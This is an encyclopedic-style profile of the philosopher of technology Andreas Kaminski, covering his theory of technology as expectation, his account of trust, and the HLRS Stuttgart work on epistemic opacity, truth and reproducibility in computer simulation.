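# Andreas Kaminski: a philosopher of technology between Darmstadt and the Stuttgart supercomputing centre

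## Who is Andreas Kaminski, and what did the Darmstadt dissertation argue?

Andreas Kaminski is a German philosopher of science and technology and a professor at the Technical University of Darmstadt (TU Darmstadt). Most of Kaminski's research concerns computer-based science and the nature of trust. The two subjects are connected by a practical problem, since scientists now depend on calculations that nobody can check line by line.

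Kaminski studied philosophy in Berlin and Darmstadt and received a doctorate in Darmstadt in 2008, according to Kaminski's university page, *Prof. Dr. Andreas Kaminski*. A shortened version of the dissertation was published as a book in 2010. In 2014 Kaminski began to build a philosophy department at the High-Performance Computing Center Stuttgart (HLRS), a national supercomputing centre at the University of Stuttgart. Kaminski became a stand-in professor in the summer of 2020 and was a visiting professor at RWTH Aachen from the summer of 2021. Also in 2021, Kaminski completed the habilitation, the German qualification after the doctorate that traditionally opens the way to a professorship, at Marburg with a thesis on trust. Kaminski now holds the chair in Darmstadt, and HLRS lists Kaminski as the former head of the Stuttgart group on its page *Prof. Dr. Andreas Kaminski*. Some older profiles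 are still online, including *Dr. Andreas Kaminski*, which dates from the Aachen period and gives the job title as research scientist in Stuttgart.

The philosophy of technology asks what technology is and how it changes the way people live, act and come to know things. The common definition of technology as tools that people use to reach their ends suits a hammer, but it suits a power grid less well and hardly suits a technology that so far exists only in research proposals. Kaminski's own branch of the field, which Kaminski calls technical epistemology, studies what technology contributes to gaining knowledge. Kaminski argues that so much apparatus stands between researcher and object in a modern laboratory that research there looks nothing like the traditional philosophical picture, in which a single person learns about an object by looking directly at it.

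Computer simulation is a good example of such apparatus. Simulating a system means running a mathematical model of it step by step on a computer to learn how the system behaves. Weather forecasters, for instance, divide the atmosphere into boxes and give each box a temperature, a pressure and a wind. The computer calculates what those values will be a few minutes later, then repeats the process many times.

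A computer program can produce a figure for tomorrow's rain without anyone having followed the steps that led to it. The American philosopher Paul Humphreys named this condition epistemic opacity in *Extending Ourselves* (2004). His 2009 paper gave the usual definition, which is that a process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of the process that matter to the knowledge it yields. It is essentially opaque if the person could not know them all, given the kind of being that person is. Opacity is therefore relative to a person, and a program may be more opaque to the scientist who runs it than to the one who wrote it. Kaminski (2018) still called the concept notoriously underdetermined in *Der Erfolg der Modellierung und das Ende der Modelle* (The Success of Modelling and the End of Models).

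### Technology as a form of expecting

The dissertation covers more than computing. The book version is titled *Technik als Erwartung* (Technology as Expectation) and subtitled "Outlines of a general philosophy of technology". The publisher's description, reprinted on the Swiss bookseller CeDe.ch's page for the book, opens with the question of what a light switch, nanotechnology and the risks of nuclear power have in common. Kaminski answers that the technical element in all three consists in some form of expecting.

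Kaminski claims that expecting belongs to what technology is, and that a general theory can start from there. This goes further than the widely accepted point that people have expectations about technology, such as profit for investors, convenience for buyers and efficiency for managers. Gerhard Banse, a fellow philosopher of technology, points out in his review *Erwartungen über „Erwartungen“* (2012) that Kaminski is not mainly interested in these expectations.

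Kaminski's argument requires a broader concept of expectation than the everyday one, in which an expectation belongs to one person and concerns the future. He also attributes expectations to groups, organisations, institutions and whole societies. These expectations can differ in kind (a norm that others should keep to, a guess about what a partner will do next, a sense that the future will be nothing like the present), and they can span decades or half a second. Kaminski picks out four forms and gives each a part of the book.

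Potential expectation (*Potenzialerwartung*) concerns technologies that nobody can yet touch or try out, but that people believe could change society as a whole. Kaminski's cases are atomic technology after 1900 and the beginnings of biotechnology and nanotechnology. He asks how technologies that do not yet exist can raise such hopes.

Kaminski's explanation relies on beliefs such as "energy is scarce" and "life is limited", which are neither truths of logic nor ordinary findings of experience. People treat them as all but necessary and build their lives around them, though in principle they could turn out false. The background is Ludwig Wittgenstein's late notes *On Certainty*, in which he observed that "this is my hand" is not a truth of logic, but that it would still be odd to call it a hypothesis. Such certainties support one another. If energy stopped being scarce, assumptions about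 work, prices and the location of cities would fail too. A new technology that calls one of these beliefs into question therefore seems to open a whole way of life to change.

Kaminski uses the same model to explain conflicts and anxieties over technology, and I find it more illuminating there than for hope.

Engineers can address a specific fear by showing that a particular reactor will not leak. This does not reassure people who sense that their picture of the world is no longer secure, because they are not afraid of any one thing.

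Familiarity expectation (*Vertrautheitserwartung*) is nearly the opposite. It concerns technology so ordinary that nobody notices it until it fails. At a cash machine, people raise a hand to take the card and the money before either has appeared. The expectation is part of the movement, and they make no conscious prediction. People likewise expect a light to come on when they press the switch, and they notice that expectation when the bulb is dead.

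Trust expectation (*Vertrauenserwartung*) comes into play where a technology carries risks that its users cannot fully assess, as with nuclear power. It includes distrust.

Workability expectation (*Funktionierbarkeitserwartung*) concerns things that do not work because they are broken or not yet fully developed. Someone repairing a washing machine expects to get it working, and the fact that it does not work yet does not undermine that expectation. Banse describes the expectation as robust against disappointment. An engineer can still expect a prototype to work after watching it fail forty times, whereas a single failure is enough to upset the familiarity of a light switch.

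Kaminski also wants to show how the four forms are connected, since separate descriptions would not make a general theory. Potential and familiarity are diametrically opposed, because a visionary technology unsettles the everyday world while a familiar one has disappeared into it. Trust and workability mediate between them. The life of a device illustrates this fairly well. Developers keep working on an invention through years of failure because they expect that it can work. It then reaches users who cannot judge its dangers and must trust it or refuse it. If all goes well, they stop thinking about it. The process also reverses, when a device breaks down and needs a repairer or when news of a hazard makes people wonder about something they had used for years.

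Kaminski divides his space unevenly among the four forms. Potential expectation fills almost a hundred pages. Workability starts on page 267 of a 306-page book that includes a bibliography of about twenty pages. That leaves little room for the form he needs to explain how anything gets built or repaired.

### Can anyone trust a machine?

People trust friends, doctors and, in a slightly stretched sense, organisations, but it is less clear what trusting a bridge could mean. Banse describes two positions. Some philosophers think that trusting a bridge really means trusting the people who designed it and those who inspect it. Others think such talk is a category mistake, because a bridge is not the sort of thing that anyone can trust.

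Kaminski approaches the dispute by asking what conditions must hold before trust can arise, and he finds two, risk and not-knowing. Someone who has nothing to lose, or who already knows how things will turn out, has no need to trust. Technology meets both conditions to a high degree. Airline passengers, for example, risk their lives on a machine that almost no one on board understands.

Kaminski then says that trust brackets these conditions. A passenger who trusts the aircraft does not spend the flight estimating the odds of a crash. The risk and the ignorance are still there, but they no longer affect what the passenger thinks or does. The sociologist Georg Simmel had described trust as a state midway between knowing and not knowing. Kaminski instead holds that trust needs not-knowing to begin, and then keeps people from considering it. Distrust has a similar effect. A convinced opponent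 of nuclear power also treats the future as settled, but expects it to be bad.

Kaminski then asks in the book what happens when a familiar technology suddenly shows new risks, and how far people could do without trust in technology. Asbestos would be an example of such a technology. It was an ordinary building material for decades, and when its risks emerged, people who had it in their walls had to decide whom and what to believe.

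The argument makes it hard to dismiss talk of trusting technology as careless wording, but it does not settle the dispute. Risk and not-knowing are necessary for trust, but they may not be sufficient. A walker on a frozen lake runs a risk and does not know how thick the ice is, yet many philosophers would still say that the walker relies on the ice and does not trust it. Annette Baier drew this distinction in 1986, arguing that people who break a trust betray someone, whereas a thing that fails only disappoints. A defender of the category-mistake view can therefore grant Kaminski both conditions and still object that a collapsing bridge betrays no one. The objection is strong if trust is a relation to someone who can let you down, but weak if trust is a way of expecting a definite future. Kaminski returned to the question of what trust is in the habilitation.

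### Banse's review

Banse's review appeared in December 2012 in *Technikfolgenabschätzung – Theorie und Praxis*, a German journal of technology assessment. CeDe.ch lists two other reviews, one in a bulletin for librarians and one in a theological journal.

Banse liked much of the book, writing that philosophers had never made expectation a central topic and that this might now change. Banse also credited Kaminski with bringing together ideas, on trust for example, that readers otherwise have to collect from scattered places. But Banse found the book unnecessarily hard to read, especially the parts on potential and familiarity, where Kaminski's own argument alternates with long digressions on Heidegger, Husserl and Wittgenstein.

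One of Banse's objections is that Kaminski leaves the relation between a philosophy and a theory of technology unclear. The subtitle promises a general *philosophy* of technology, but inside the book Kaminski sets out to develop a general *theory* of technology, and Banse does not think these are the same. The difference matters because a theory of technology has to describe and explain how technology arises and spreads, and competes with the accounts of sociologists and engineers, while a philosophy of technology can confine itself to what the word "technology" means and what follows from it.

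Banse also wanted more comparison with general theories, in particular the theory of sociotechnical systems, which treats machines and the people who make and run them as parts of one system. Banse suggested that this comparison could help Kaminski understand technology both as material things and as expectation, and show how each depends on the other. This objection seems to me the more serious one.

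Whether a repairer's expectation comes true depends on the state of the washing machine, which cannot be learned by analysing expectation. Banse added that one could instead start from another immaterial concept, *Zumutung*, meaning the demands that technology makes on people, including the challenges it poses.

Kaminski anticipated several objections and discusses them near the start of the book, from page 17 on. Part of the defence is that a general theory has to cover discovery, development, everyday use and history, and the four forms of expecting do cover all of these. Banse thought that the objections still partly held at the end of the book. Such breadth is a weak answer to the demand for comparison, because the theory of sociotechnical systems covers the same ground. Banse reports no answer to the objection about the shift from philosophy to theory. Banse's verdict was still favourable.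 Despite these reservations, the book had met the reviewer's expectations, and Banse hoped that Kaminski would take the project further.

### Learning machines and psychological tests

Kaminski's next publications dealt with narrower subjects. In 2010 Kaminski and Sebastian Harrach proposed a multi-level concept of abduction in a six-page conference paper, *Do abductive machines exist?* Abduction is the step from a puzzling observation to a hypothesis that would explain it, as when a doctor sees a rash and thinks of measles. Computers carry out deductions, and learning programs generalise from examples. Whether any machine comes up with explanations is harder to say, partly because it is unclear what should count as doing so. Harrach later published a book on machine-learning artefacts (Harrach, 2014).

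Kaminski's own chapter on learning machines came out in the same year, in a volume on "informal technisation" that Kaminski edited with the philosopher Andreas Gelhard. The title asks whether such machines are "naturalised, transclassical, non-trivial", and the last term comes from the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster. A trivial machine in Foerster's sense always gives the same output *y* for the same input *x*, so that *y* = *f*(*x*). In a non-trivial machine the output also depends on an internal state *z*, so that *y* = *f*(*x*, *z*), and each input changes that state. A program that learns from its users is non-trivial in this sense, so the same button can have a different effect tomorrow, and an observer who sees only inputs and outputs may never work out the rule.

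Foerster held that no real device is trivial, since all devices wear out and break. Kaminski had already used this idea to explain how people deal with technology in everyday life. They treat a light switch as if it were trivial, and this rarely causes problems. The habit is less safe with a learning machine, because the machine changes its behaviour even when nothing has gone wrong.

Kaminski also sees psychological tests as a technology. On Kaminski's account, people began around 1900 to seek knowledge of themselves and others through measurement rather than introspection and descriptions of character, at first with intelligence and aptitude tests and later with tests of personality and competence. Kaminski asks how this affected people's relations with themselves and with one another, and the opportunities open to them. Gelhard (2012) argues in *Das Dispositiv der Eignung* that the subject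 matters because everyday testing regulates who gets an education, a job or a position, whereas histories of psychology that start from Freud lead towards therapy and avant-garde art. An aptitude score also fits the dissertation's scheme rather well, since it is an expectation about what a person will be able to do.

From 2014 to 2018, Kaminski was spokesperson for a research network on the history of psychological testing techniques from 1900 to 2000, funded by the German Research Foundation (DFG). In February 2015, Kaminski, Gelhard and the historian of education Sabine Reh ran a workshop on techniques of examination. The programme, *Techniken der Prüfung*, lists a talk by Kaminski on psychometric tests in everyday life. Kaminski's chapter on measuring intelligence, which PhilPeople's page *Andreas Kaminski* dates to 2016, examines psychometrics from the perspective of the philosophy of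 technology. By then Kaminski had worked among the simulation scientists in Stuttgart for two years.

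## How did a philosopher come to build a department inside a supercomputing centre?

HLRS runs very large computers that other people use for their calculations. It began in 1996 as Germany's first national centre for high-performance computing, according to its *Annual Report 2023*. Germany has two others, in Jülich and Garching. The Stuttgart centre specialises in engineering, and more than 130 research projects used its machines in 2023.

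Companies use them too. Porsche, for instance, simulates rain on a digital model of a new car to find out whether water gets in. According to *Digitale Zwillinge* (2023), a *bild der wissenschaft* supplement that HLRS helped to produce, simulating about five seconds of heavy rain on a complete car took 256 processor cores 53 hours. Porsche needs reasons to believe the result that don't depend on retracing the calculation.

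### Why the director wanted philosophers

Michael Resch, a mathematician, has been director of HLRS since 2003. In an interview for the supplement, he said the centre had thought hard about how to make simulation understandable to the general public and had founded a philosophy department for this purpose. He said no other computing centre had one like it. The department's members discuss with sociologists and political scientists how to explain complicated material so that people can follow and accept it.

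A philosopher might object to the last part, because a good explanation of a simulation sometimes gives people reasons to reject its results, and a department whose job was to win acceptance would have to keep quiet about them. Resch, however, discussed such reasons openly in the interview. One of his examples was the 2010 Love Parade in Duisburg, a music festival at which 21 people died in a crush. Experts had simulated the event beforehand and found that the organisers' safety plan could work. Resch thinks a group of visitors probably turned round in the middle of the stream of people, which the plan did not account for, and set off a panic.

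Resch still calls that simulation scientifically excellent, and concludes that nobody can calculate what people will do. Whether it was excellent depends on its purpose. It may have been a faultless calculation of how crowds move under stated assumptions, but the organisers needed to know whether the site was safe.

Resch was interested in such questions before the department existed. In 2013 he published an essay titled "What's the Result? Thoughts of a Center Director on Simulation", and Falling Walls' *Michael M. Resch*, a speaker profile from the same year, mentions collaborations with sociologists and philosophers. HLRS's *Curriculum Vitae, Prof.-Ing. Michael Resch* lists the theory of science among his research interests. It also quotes Friedrich Hayek on how unbearable the world would be if eminent specialists could pursue their ideals unchecked, an unusual motto for the head of a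 technical institute.

The public record does not show how HLRS came to choose Kaminski. Resch has explained why the centre wanted philosophers, and Kaminski's university profile gives the year 2014 but not who approached whom. Christoph Hubig may have been the link, though this is only a guess. Hubig, a philosopher of technology, held a chair in Stuttgart before moving to Darmstadt, where Kaminski had earned a doctorate.

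### The department and its way of working

Sources disagree about when the department began. Kaminski dates it to 2014, but bild der wissenschaft gives 2016. The talks by Nico Formanek, the present head, on HLRS's *Project Reproducibility and Simulation avoidance* include one from November 2024 called "Eight Years of Philosophy @HLRS", which also implies 2016. The dates are probably compatible. Kaminski was already working with the centre's staff by 2015, when a chapter he wrote with Resch, Uwe Küster and Björn Schembera, "Simulation als List" (Simulation as Cunning), came out, and 2016 may be when the group became a formal unit. Transforming Simulation, a project on the meaning and impact of simulation, also started at HLRS in 2016.

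The department was small. In *The Science and Art of Simulation I*, Resch, Kaminski and Gehring (2017) still called it newly founded and counted four doctoral students and two postdoctoral researchers, in a centre with about a hundred engineers, scientists, mathematicians and computer scientists. The department also came to include two junior research groups, a German arrangement that lets researchers lead a small team before they hold a professorship. In 2023 Formanek again counted six staff. All of them had two qualifications, often a degree in mathematics or a natural science followed by a doctorate in philosophy or the social sciences.

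The Stuttgart group works alongside simulation scientists, whereas philosophers of science usually study simulation through published papers. According to HLRS, the philosophers and scientists write research proposals and publications together and share events and teaching. This lets the philosophers follow a method step by step. In a car simulation, for example, engineers cover the body with well over ten million small surfaces, then divide the model into regions so that many processors can work on it at once. Someone has to decide how to do this, and a philosopher who reads only the finished paper may never learn of the decision.

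Some of the work is empirical. In one project, researchers studied how parents of small children with deformed skulls decide about cosmetic operations, and whether simulations of the outcome influence them. The researchers surveyed parents and followed their discussions in online forums.

The department also gives more weight to the philosophy of technology than is usual in this field. Philosophers of science have mostly asked whether a simulation is more like an experiment or more like a theoretical argument. Resch and his two co-editors think this question has limited value, since it compares simulation with older practices without explaining simulation itself. They also regard simulation as a medium rather than a tool, because it shapes how people think, decide and understand. Kaminski's dissertation had likewise looked beyond devices. The editors state their view more than they argue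 for it, and they refer readers to Hubig for the philosophical background.

### The collaborators

Petra Gehring, a philosopher at TU Darmstadt, linked the project to Kaminski's old university. Her institute founded the workshop series with the Stuttgart department and supplied expertise in the philosophy of science, technology and engineering.

In her own chapter in the 2017 volume, Gehring says she thinks that the people who study simulation, including those in Stuttgart, should not expect to share a method. Physicists, architects, economists and epidemiologists all simulate, but there is no single science of simulation, and no discipline is central to it. Simulation procedures are not all one thing just because they are new. Gehring therefore wants research about simulation to be as broad as possible across the humanities and social sciences, and hesitates to claim the task for philosophy.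 She admits that this is partly a matter of academic territorial politics.

The next chapter in the book, Resch's *On the missing coherent theory of simulation* (2017), takes a different direction. Resch writes as an engineer and puts questions to philosophers and social scientists. He concludes that simulation lacks a coherent theory, although important building blocks exist. The two chapters do not strictly contradict each other, but if simulation is as mixed a field as Gehring describes, the building blocks may belong to several theories, and a single theory may be a long way off.

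Hubig contributed the idea of technology as a medium, which he had developed in his three-volume *Die Kunst des Möglichen* (The Art of the Possible). For the 2017 volume, he and Kaminski also wrote a chapter on what truth and error mean in a computer simulation.

Two visiting scholars joined the department in 2018 and 2019, and HLRS's *Visiting Scholars Look Inside Simulation's "Black Box"* describes their work. One of them, Johannes Lenhard from Bielefeld, trained as a mathematician before turning to the philosophy and history of computing in 2001. Lenhard is interested in how scientists adjust a model's parameters until its output comes close to the observed data. With enough parameters they can reproduce almost any behaviour, much as a polynomial with ten free coefficients can pass through any ten points with different *x*-values, whatever produced them. Such a model may predict well without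 containing any general law. Lenhard asks whether this is still science, and calls it a completely new option.

Nicole Saam, a sociologist from Erlangen-Nuremberg, wanted to measure epistemic opacity. She drew up a framework and a questionnaire, and her team began to interview groups of scientists who ran their simulations at HLRS. Saam expected that opacity could arise because the numerical model was unstable, because scientists had simplified it to save computing time, or because several teams had built it and each understood only a part.

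Saam also noticed that a principal investigator and a graduate student can find the same simulation opaque in different ways, so it is unclear whether the questionnaire measures the simulation or the person answering. Like Humphreys, she treats opacity as a relation between the two. If the measurement worked, scientists could learn in advance which kinds of model tend to cause problems. When HLRS reported on the study, the interviews were still going on and Saam did not yet have a scale for opacity.

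### The workshops and the books

The Science and Art of Simulation (SAS) began as a series of workshops. Every autumn, computer scientists, engineers, historians and social scientists met philosophers in Stuttgart. The department ran a second series with Saam in the spring, on sociological questions. The founders used "art" to mean the humanities and social sciences, the craft of running simulations, and the skill of deciding what to do with a result.

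The first book, from 2017, has eleven chapters besides the introduction. They cover how to study simulations, how to understand their results in politics and society, and what kind of knowledge simulations give. The second, *The Science and Art of Simulation* (Resch, Formánek and colleagues, 2024), is about trust in science. Kaminski co-edited it and wrote the introduction. Its seventeen chapters extend well beyond computing, and include one on using lotteries to fund research and another on the first images of a black hole.

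HLRS calls *Trust and Disinformation* (2026) the third volume. It grew out of a conference that the philosophy programme organised. Kaminski co-edited the book and wrote its opening chapter with Michael Herrmann and Jörn Wiengarn. They ask what makes disinformation so hard to combat.

Some catalogues list a second SAS volume for 2021, which would make the 2026 book the fourth. HLRS does not include that volume in its own list of the series, and its numbering leaves no room for one, so the 2024 book on trust in science must be the second. The 2021 entry is probably for a book that the publisher announced but did not publish at the time.

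Saam, Resch and Kaminski edited *Simulieren und Entscheiden* (Simulating and Deciding) in 2019, which HLRS lists separately from the series. The book covers how researchers model decisions, how simulations support decisions in organisations and politics, and the decisions that modellers have to make, which can greatly affect the results.

### The Sociopolitical Advisory Council

In 2018 Resch and Kaminski took the discussion outside the university by convening a Sociopolitical Advisory Council. It began work on 9 April, according to the University of Stuttgart's *Sociopolitical Advisory Council helps the HLRS gain more perspective* (2018). Its members came from fields such as care, architecture, education and journalism, and its head was Ortwin Renn, then a scientific director at the Institute for Advanced Sustainability Studies in Potsdam.

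Resch worried that scientific and economic interests decided what the centre's computers worked on, and wanted more of society to benefit. The council was to identify social problems that simulations could help with, and HLRS planned to support research projects on them. The council assumed that simulation is useful, which Resch called indisputable, and looked for more places to use it, whereas the department's philosophers were asking what a simulation can show. Renn added the condition that simulations must not harm ethical values and must take account of what people prefer.

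### The yearbook and other editorial work

Kaminski has co-edited the *Jahrbuch Technikphilosophie*, a German yearbook of the philosophy of technology, since its first issue. Friedrich, Gehring and colleagues (2022) call *Kunst und Werk* (Art and Work) the eighth annual volume, which puts the first in 2015. The first editors were Gerhard Gamm, Gehring, Hubig, Kaminski and Alfred Nordmann. By 2021 Alexander Friedrich had replaced Gamm. The yearbook brought together largely the same people as the SAS project, and Lenhard wrote for the first issue.

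Each issue has a theme. The first was "Thing and System" and the second was "Cunning and Death", which included the chapter on simulation as cunning. The 2022 editors recall that German schools once taught art and *Werken* (handicraft) as separate subjects, with handicraft mainly for boys and needlework for girls. They use the idea of a "work" to reconsider how art and technology belong together. The 2023 theme, "The Human Factor", concerns the picture of human beings that designers build into machines and user interfaces.

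The yearbook's tables of contents are a more reliable guide to what Kaminski wrote for it than PhilPeople, which lists the 2021 issue's list of contributors as a work by Kaminski and the other four editors and seems to treat further items in the same way. The 2022 issue has no chapter by Kaminski. "Simulation als List" is a genuine chapter, since it appears in both Resch's list of publications and Kaminski's own on PUMA, a publication database at the University of Stuttgart.

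Kaminski is also on the editorial board of the journal *Philosophy and Society*.

### The department under Formanek

Formanek took over as head in 2023. He was already a member of the group and had taught the philosophy of computer science since 2017, according to HLRS's *Nico Formanek*. The unit is now called the Department of Philosophy of Computational Sciences, and it studies machine learning as well as simulation. According to HLRS's *Philosophy of Computational Sciences*, it still holds the autumn workshops, invites scientists and practitioners to discuss its research in small groups, and runs a seminar on quantum computing and other alternatives to the ordinary computer. Formanek and others also work on the project Trust in Information.

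Formanek's current project is about reproducibility, the requirement that repeating a computation under the stated conditions gives the same result. On a supercomputer this can fail even when nobody has made a mistake. Computers round numbers after each step, so the order in which numbers are added can change the sum. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total then rounds to 1.01. When thousands of processors share a sum, the order can vary from one run to the next.

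Formanek asks how reproducible people should expect simulations to be under these conditions. He also studies what happens when scientists replace part of a simulation with a machine-learning model that needs less computing power but has reproducibility problems of its own. The tie to Darmstadt continued after the change of head. In April 2024 Formanek spoke there at a joint colloquium of HLRS and TU Darmstadt.

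## What did the Stuttgart work show about opacity in simulation and machine learning?

Kaminski distinguishes three kinds of opacity that can keep scientists from understanding what a computer is calculating. Opacity is technical when they use equipment without following what happens inside it, social when they rely on colleagues whose work they cannot judge, and mathematical when they calculate with equations whose behaviour they cannot foresee. He claims that only mathematical opacity is unique to computer simulation.

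The distinction dates from 2018. Hubig and Kaminski had already asked the more basic question of what it means for a simulation to be true.

### What would make a simulation true?

Simulation scientists write a lot about verification (checking that a program solves its equations correctly) and validation (checking that the results describe the real system well enough). In their chapter of the 2017 volume by Resch and colleagues, Hubig and Kaminski complain that philosophers joined this discussion without asking what truth is. The obvious answer is that a simulation is true if its results match the facts.

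It is not always clear which facts those are. One of the chapter's examples is a project in which 70 research teams studied how the liver breaks down drugs, so that doctors could fit the dose to the patient. To keep the task manageable, the researchers simulated the liver of a mouse, which served as a model for the human liver. Such a simulation could match the mouse liver perfectly and still lead doctors to the wrong dose for a person.

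Another difficulty is the number of steps in a simulation. Scientists describe a system in physical terms, turn the description into equations, replace the equations with a numerical approximation, write a program and run it. Then they turn the output into pictures and use them to make a forecast. An approximation never matches its equations exactly, so someone has to judge whether it is close enough. Hubig and Kaminski follow Wittgenstein in arguing that what counts as close enough depends on the purpose. Porsche's rain simulation may be accurate enough to show whether water gets into a car, but not to predict the path of a single drop.

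Measurements do not remove the problem. Scientists need the simulation because their data are incomplete, so they can compare only part of it with reality. Agreement in that part may merely reflect the adjusted parameters that interest Lenhard, and the model can still be wrong elsewhere.

Hubig and Kaminski therefore propose a pragmatic theory of truth, on which people judge a simulation by what it reliably enables them to do. Other people must be able to produce the same effect under standard conditions, so a result is not true merely because somebody finds it useful. The theory accounts well for models that succeed although they contain known falsehoods. For instance, engineers who simulate shock waves give the fluid near the wave a viscosity far above its real value, and by 2017 they had used this trick successfully for more than fifty years.

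The theory works less well where nobody can act on the result and see what happens. Astrophysicists cannot experiment on stars, and nobody can yet compare a scenario for the distant future with the facts. For such cases Hubig and Kaminski add a theory of error about which mistakes people should prefer to risk. They generally prefer a false alarm to false reassurance, because precautions often bring other benefits and keep options open. Measures to protect the climate, for example, can also save energy. But they do not go as far as the philosopher Hans Jonas, who recommended acting on the worst forecast. They want people to weigh the consequences of each mistake.

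The preference is easy to accept in a case like the Love Parade, where false reassurance contributed to a disaster and a false alarm would have meant cancelling a festival. It is harder to apply when the precautions themselves hurt people. Hubig and Kaminski acknowledge that they offer only an outline of how to weigh such harms.

### Three kinds of opacity

A scientist who can follow a method can also justify a result by showing that every step is right. Kaminski, Resch and the HLRS numerical methods specialist Küster examined what happens when this is impossible. Their chapter, "Mathematische Opazität" (Mathematical Opacity), appeared in *Arbeit und Spiel* (2018), the yearbook issue of Friedrich, Gehring and colleagues.

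The chapter reads Humphreys's definition of opacity narrowly, as a claim about scientific method. Nature has always been opaque, and scientists use their methods to overcome this. A result can be uncertain without being opaque. A forecaster who calculates a 30 per cent chance of rain may be able to justify the whole method, even though nobody knows whether it will rain. Opacity of method is more troubling because it affects the scientist's grounds for believing the result.

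Technical opacity comes from the equipment. On a supercomputer, a program called a compiler translates the scientists' code into instructions for the machine and may reorder the calculations. Most scientists do not follow this translation. But people also use microscopes and particle detectors without knowing in detail how they work, so technical opacity is not unique to simulation.

Social opacity comes from the division of labour. HadCM3, a climate model from the British Met Office, joins a simulated atmosphere to a simulated ocean. Cloud specialists and oceanographers who work with such a model may have to trust each other's parts of it. Kaminski, Resch and Küster point out that each member of such a team understands one contribution and nobody has an overview of the whole. Social opacity also occurs outside simulation. Philosophers of testimony, who study how people come to know things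 from what others say, have shown that most knowledge depends on other people. For example, no one knows purely by their own efforts that Japan is an island state, or even which city they were born in.

Mathematical opacity is harder to explain. Humphreys had traced the opacity of simulations to the speed and complexity of the calculations. Speed is the easier of the two to understand. A typical simulation at HLRS takes 1.6 × 10¹⁷ operations, which would take a person about five billion years at one operation per second. "Complexity" is vaguer, and the chapter's main contribution is to explain what it means.

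Kaminski, Resch and Küster distinguish two ways of dealing with a mathematical model. In an *internalist* approach, people understand the model's structure, so they can see how one part affects the others and the behaviour of the whole. In an *externalist* approach, they calculate what the model does and look at the result. The physicist Richard Feynman had a similar distinction in mind when he said that he understood an equation if he could tell what would happen without solving it.

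Galileo's cannonball is a good illustration. Lenhard and Küster (2019), in *Reproducibility and the Concept of Numerical Solution*, use it to show why mathematicians value an exact solution. Without air resistance, a ball fired over level ground at speed *v* and angle *θ* travels a distance

*R* = *v*² sin(2*θ*) / *g*,

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Anyone who can read the formula sees that doubling the speed makes the ball fly four times as far, and that 45 degrees is the best angle. With realistic air resistance there is no such simple formula. The gunner has to calculate the path in small steps, and this shows where one particular ball will land. For a different speed the gunner must calculate again.

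A cannonball's flight is simple enough to guess well. In a climate model, so many processes affect one another that a scientist who changes the rule for forming clouds usually has to run the program to see the effect. Kaminski, Resch and Küster hold that opacity in simulation comes mainly from this shift from insight to calculation.

This opacity also seems to be a matter of degree, since a scientist may understand some parts of a model's behaviour but not others. In *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, San Pedro argues that opacity in general comes in degrees, and reads the 2018 chapter as allowing for this.

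### Is mathematical opacity new?

Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, two philosophers of science, argued in 2009 that the philosophical questions simulation raises are mostly familiar ones, such as how models relate to the world. They accepted that simulation was a significant and permanent addition to the methods of science. Humphreys replied that opacity was a new problem.

Kaminski, Resch and Küster partly agree with Frigg and Reiss, because they accept that technical and social opacity are older than simulation. The objection therefore affects only their claim about mathematical opacity, where it has some force. People calculated with equations that were opaque to them long before electronic computers existed. Lenhard and Küster note that a main reason for developing numerical methods was the need to calculate the paths of artillery shells.

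Kaminski could reply that scale matters. Someone who works through twenty steps by hand sees each one and may notice a pattern or a slip, whereas nobody can do this with 10¹⁷ steps. But this reply relies on the number of operations, which Humphreys had already pointed out, not on the structure of the equations. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that computers turned mathematical opacity from an occasional nuisance into a normal condition of research.

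### Four runs with different results

The 2018 chapter opens with a case that Thomas Ludwig had presented at a computing workshop in Austria the year before. Researchers ran a climate simulation four times, with the same program, the same machine and the same starting and boundary conditions. The four maps of water vapour near the equator should have been identical. They showed similar structures but differed visibly, by more than small numerical deviations.

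Lenhard and Küster describe Ludwig's case as a fluid dynamics simulation with significantly different flow patterns. The two descriptions are compatible, because the atmosphere is a fluid and its movement carries the water vapour.

Ludwig could not say what had caused the differences. Kaminski, Resch and Küster mention two possibilities, an unstable numerical method and differences in rounding. Rounding errors depend on the order of addition, the problem behind Formanek's current project, and they do not disappear when the computer keeps more digits. An extreme illustration, which is not Kaminski's own, uses double precision, a standard format with about sixteen significant digits:

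(10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 1

10¹⁶ + (−10¹⁶ + 1) = 0

In the first line the two large numbers cancel and the 1 remains. In the second line the computer must first store −10¹⁶ + 1, which is −9,999,999,999,999,999. At this size the format can represent only even whole numbers, so the computer rounds the result to −10¹⁶ and loses the 1.

When processors share a sum, this order can vary between runs, which usually changes the result only slightly. But in an unstable calculation, a tiny difference can grow until it affects the whole picture, so the two suspected causes in Ludwig's case may have worked together.

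According to Lenhard and Küster, users of the supercomputing centre quite regularly complain that two runs of the same program give different results, and assume that something is seriously wrong. Exact repetition is a common test of a simulation's validity on a machine that does one thing after another, but Lenhard and Küster think it is the wrong test for a parallel machine. Programmers can try to force the processors to work in a fixed order, but this slows the program down. Many users also need all the computing time they can get for a single run, which makes it hard to spare time for even an approximate repetition.

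Lenhard and Küster conclude from this, more generally, that the result of a simulation depends on the mathematical model and also on choices such as how to divide space into cells and which parameters to adjust. They argue that the computer therefore delivers something different from the mathematician's solution, whereas the common definition of simulation as the numerical solution of a mathematical model suggests that it delivers the same solution with a small error. They cite one comparison in which experienced groups simulated the same standard molecular model and got different results, and another in which different programs for calculating the properties of materials agreed well. Scientists therefore have to find out in each field how much agreement they can expect.

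Some of the conclusions that Kaminski, Resch and Küster draw from Ludwig's case are less secure. They say that running the program on another machine would not help, because nobody would know which result was correct. A further run would not settle that, but it might help to find the cause. If the four results agreed once the order of addition was fixed, rounding would be the likely trigger. They also say that the case would illustrate opacity even if the cause was a programming error. It would show that the scientists had been unable to follow the process, but a mistake that somebody later finds and corrects is weak evidence for a specifically mathematical kind of opacity.

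### Trusting a method without following it

The Science and Art of Simulation workshop on 28–30 November 2018 focused on opacity, and Kaminski introduced the concept there. According to HLRS's *Looking Inside Simulation's Black Box*, participants broadly agreed that opacity bears on what science is, since science relies on methods people can understand. They discussed social sources of opacity as well as the combination of advanced mathematics and computing.

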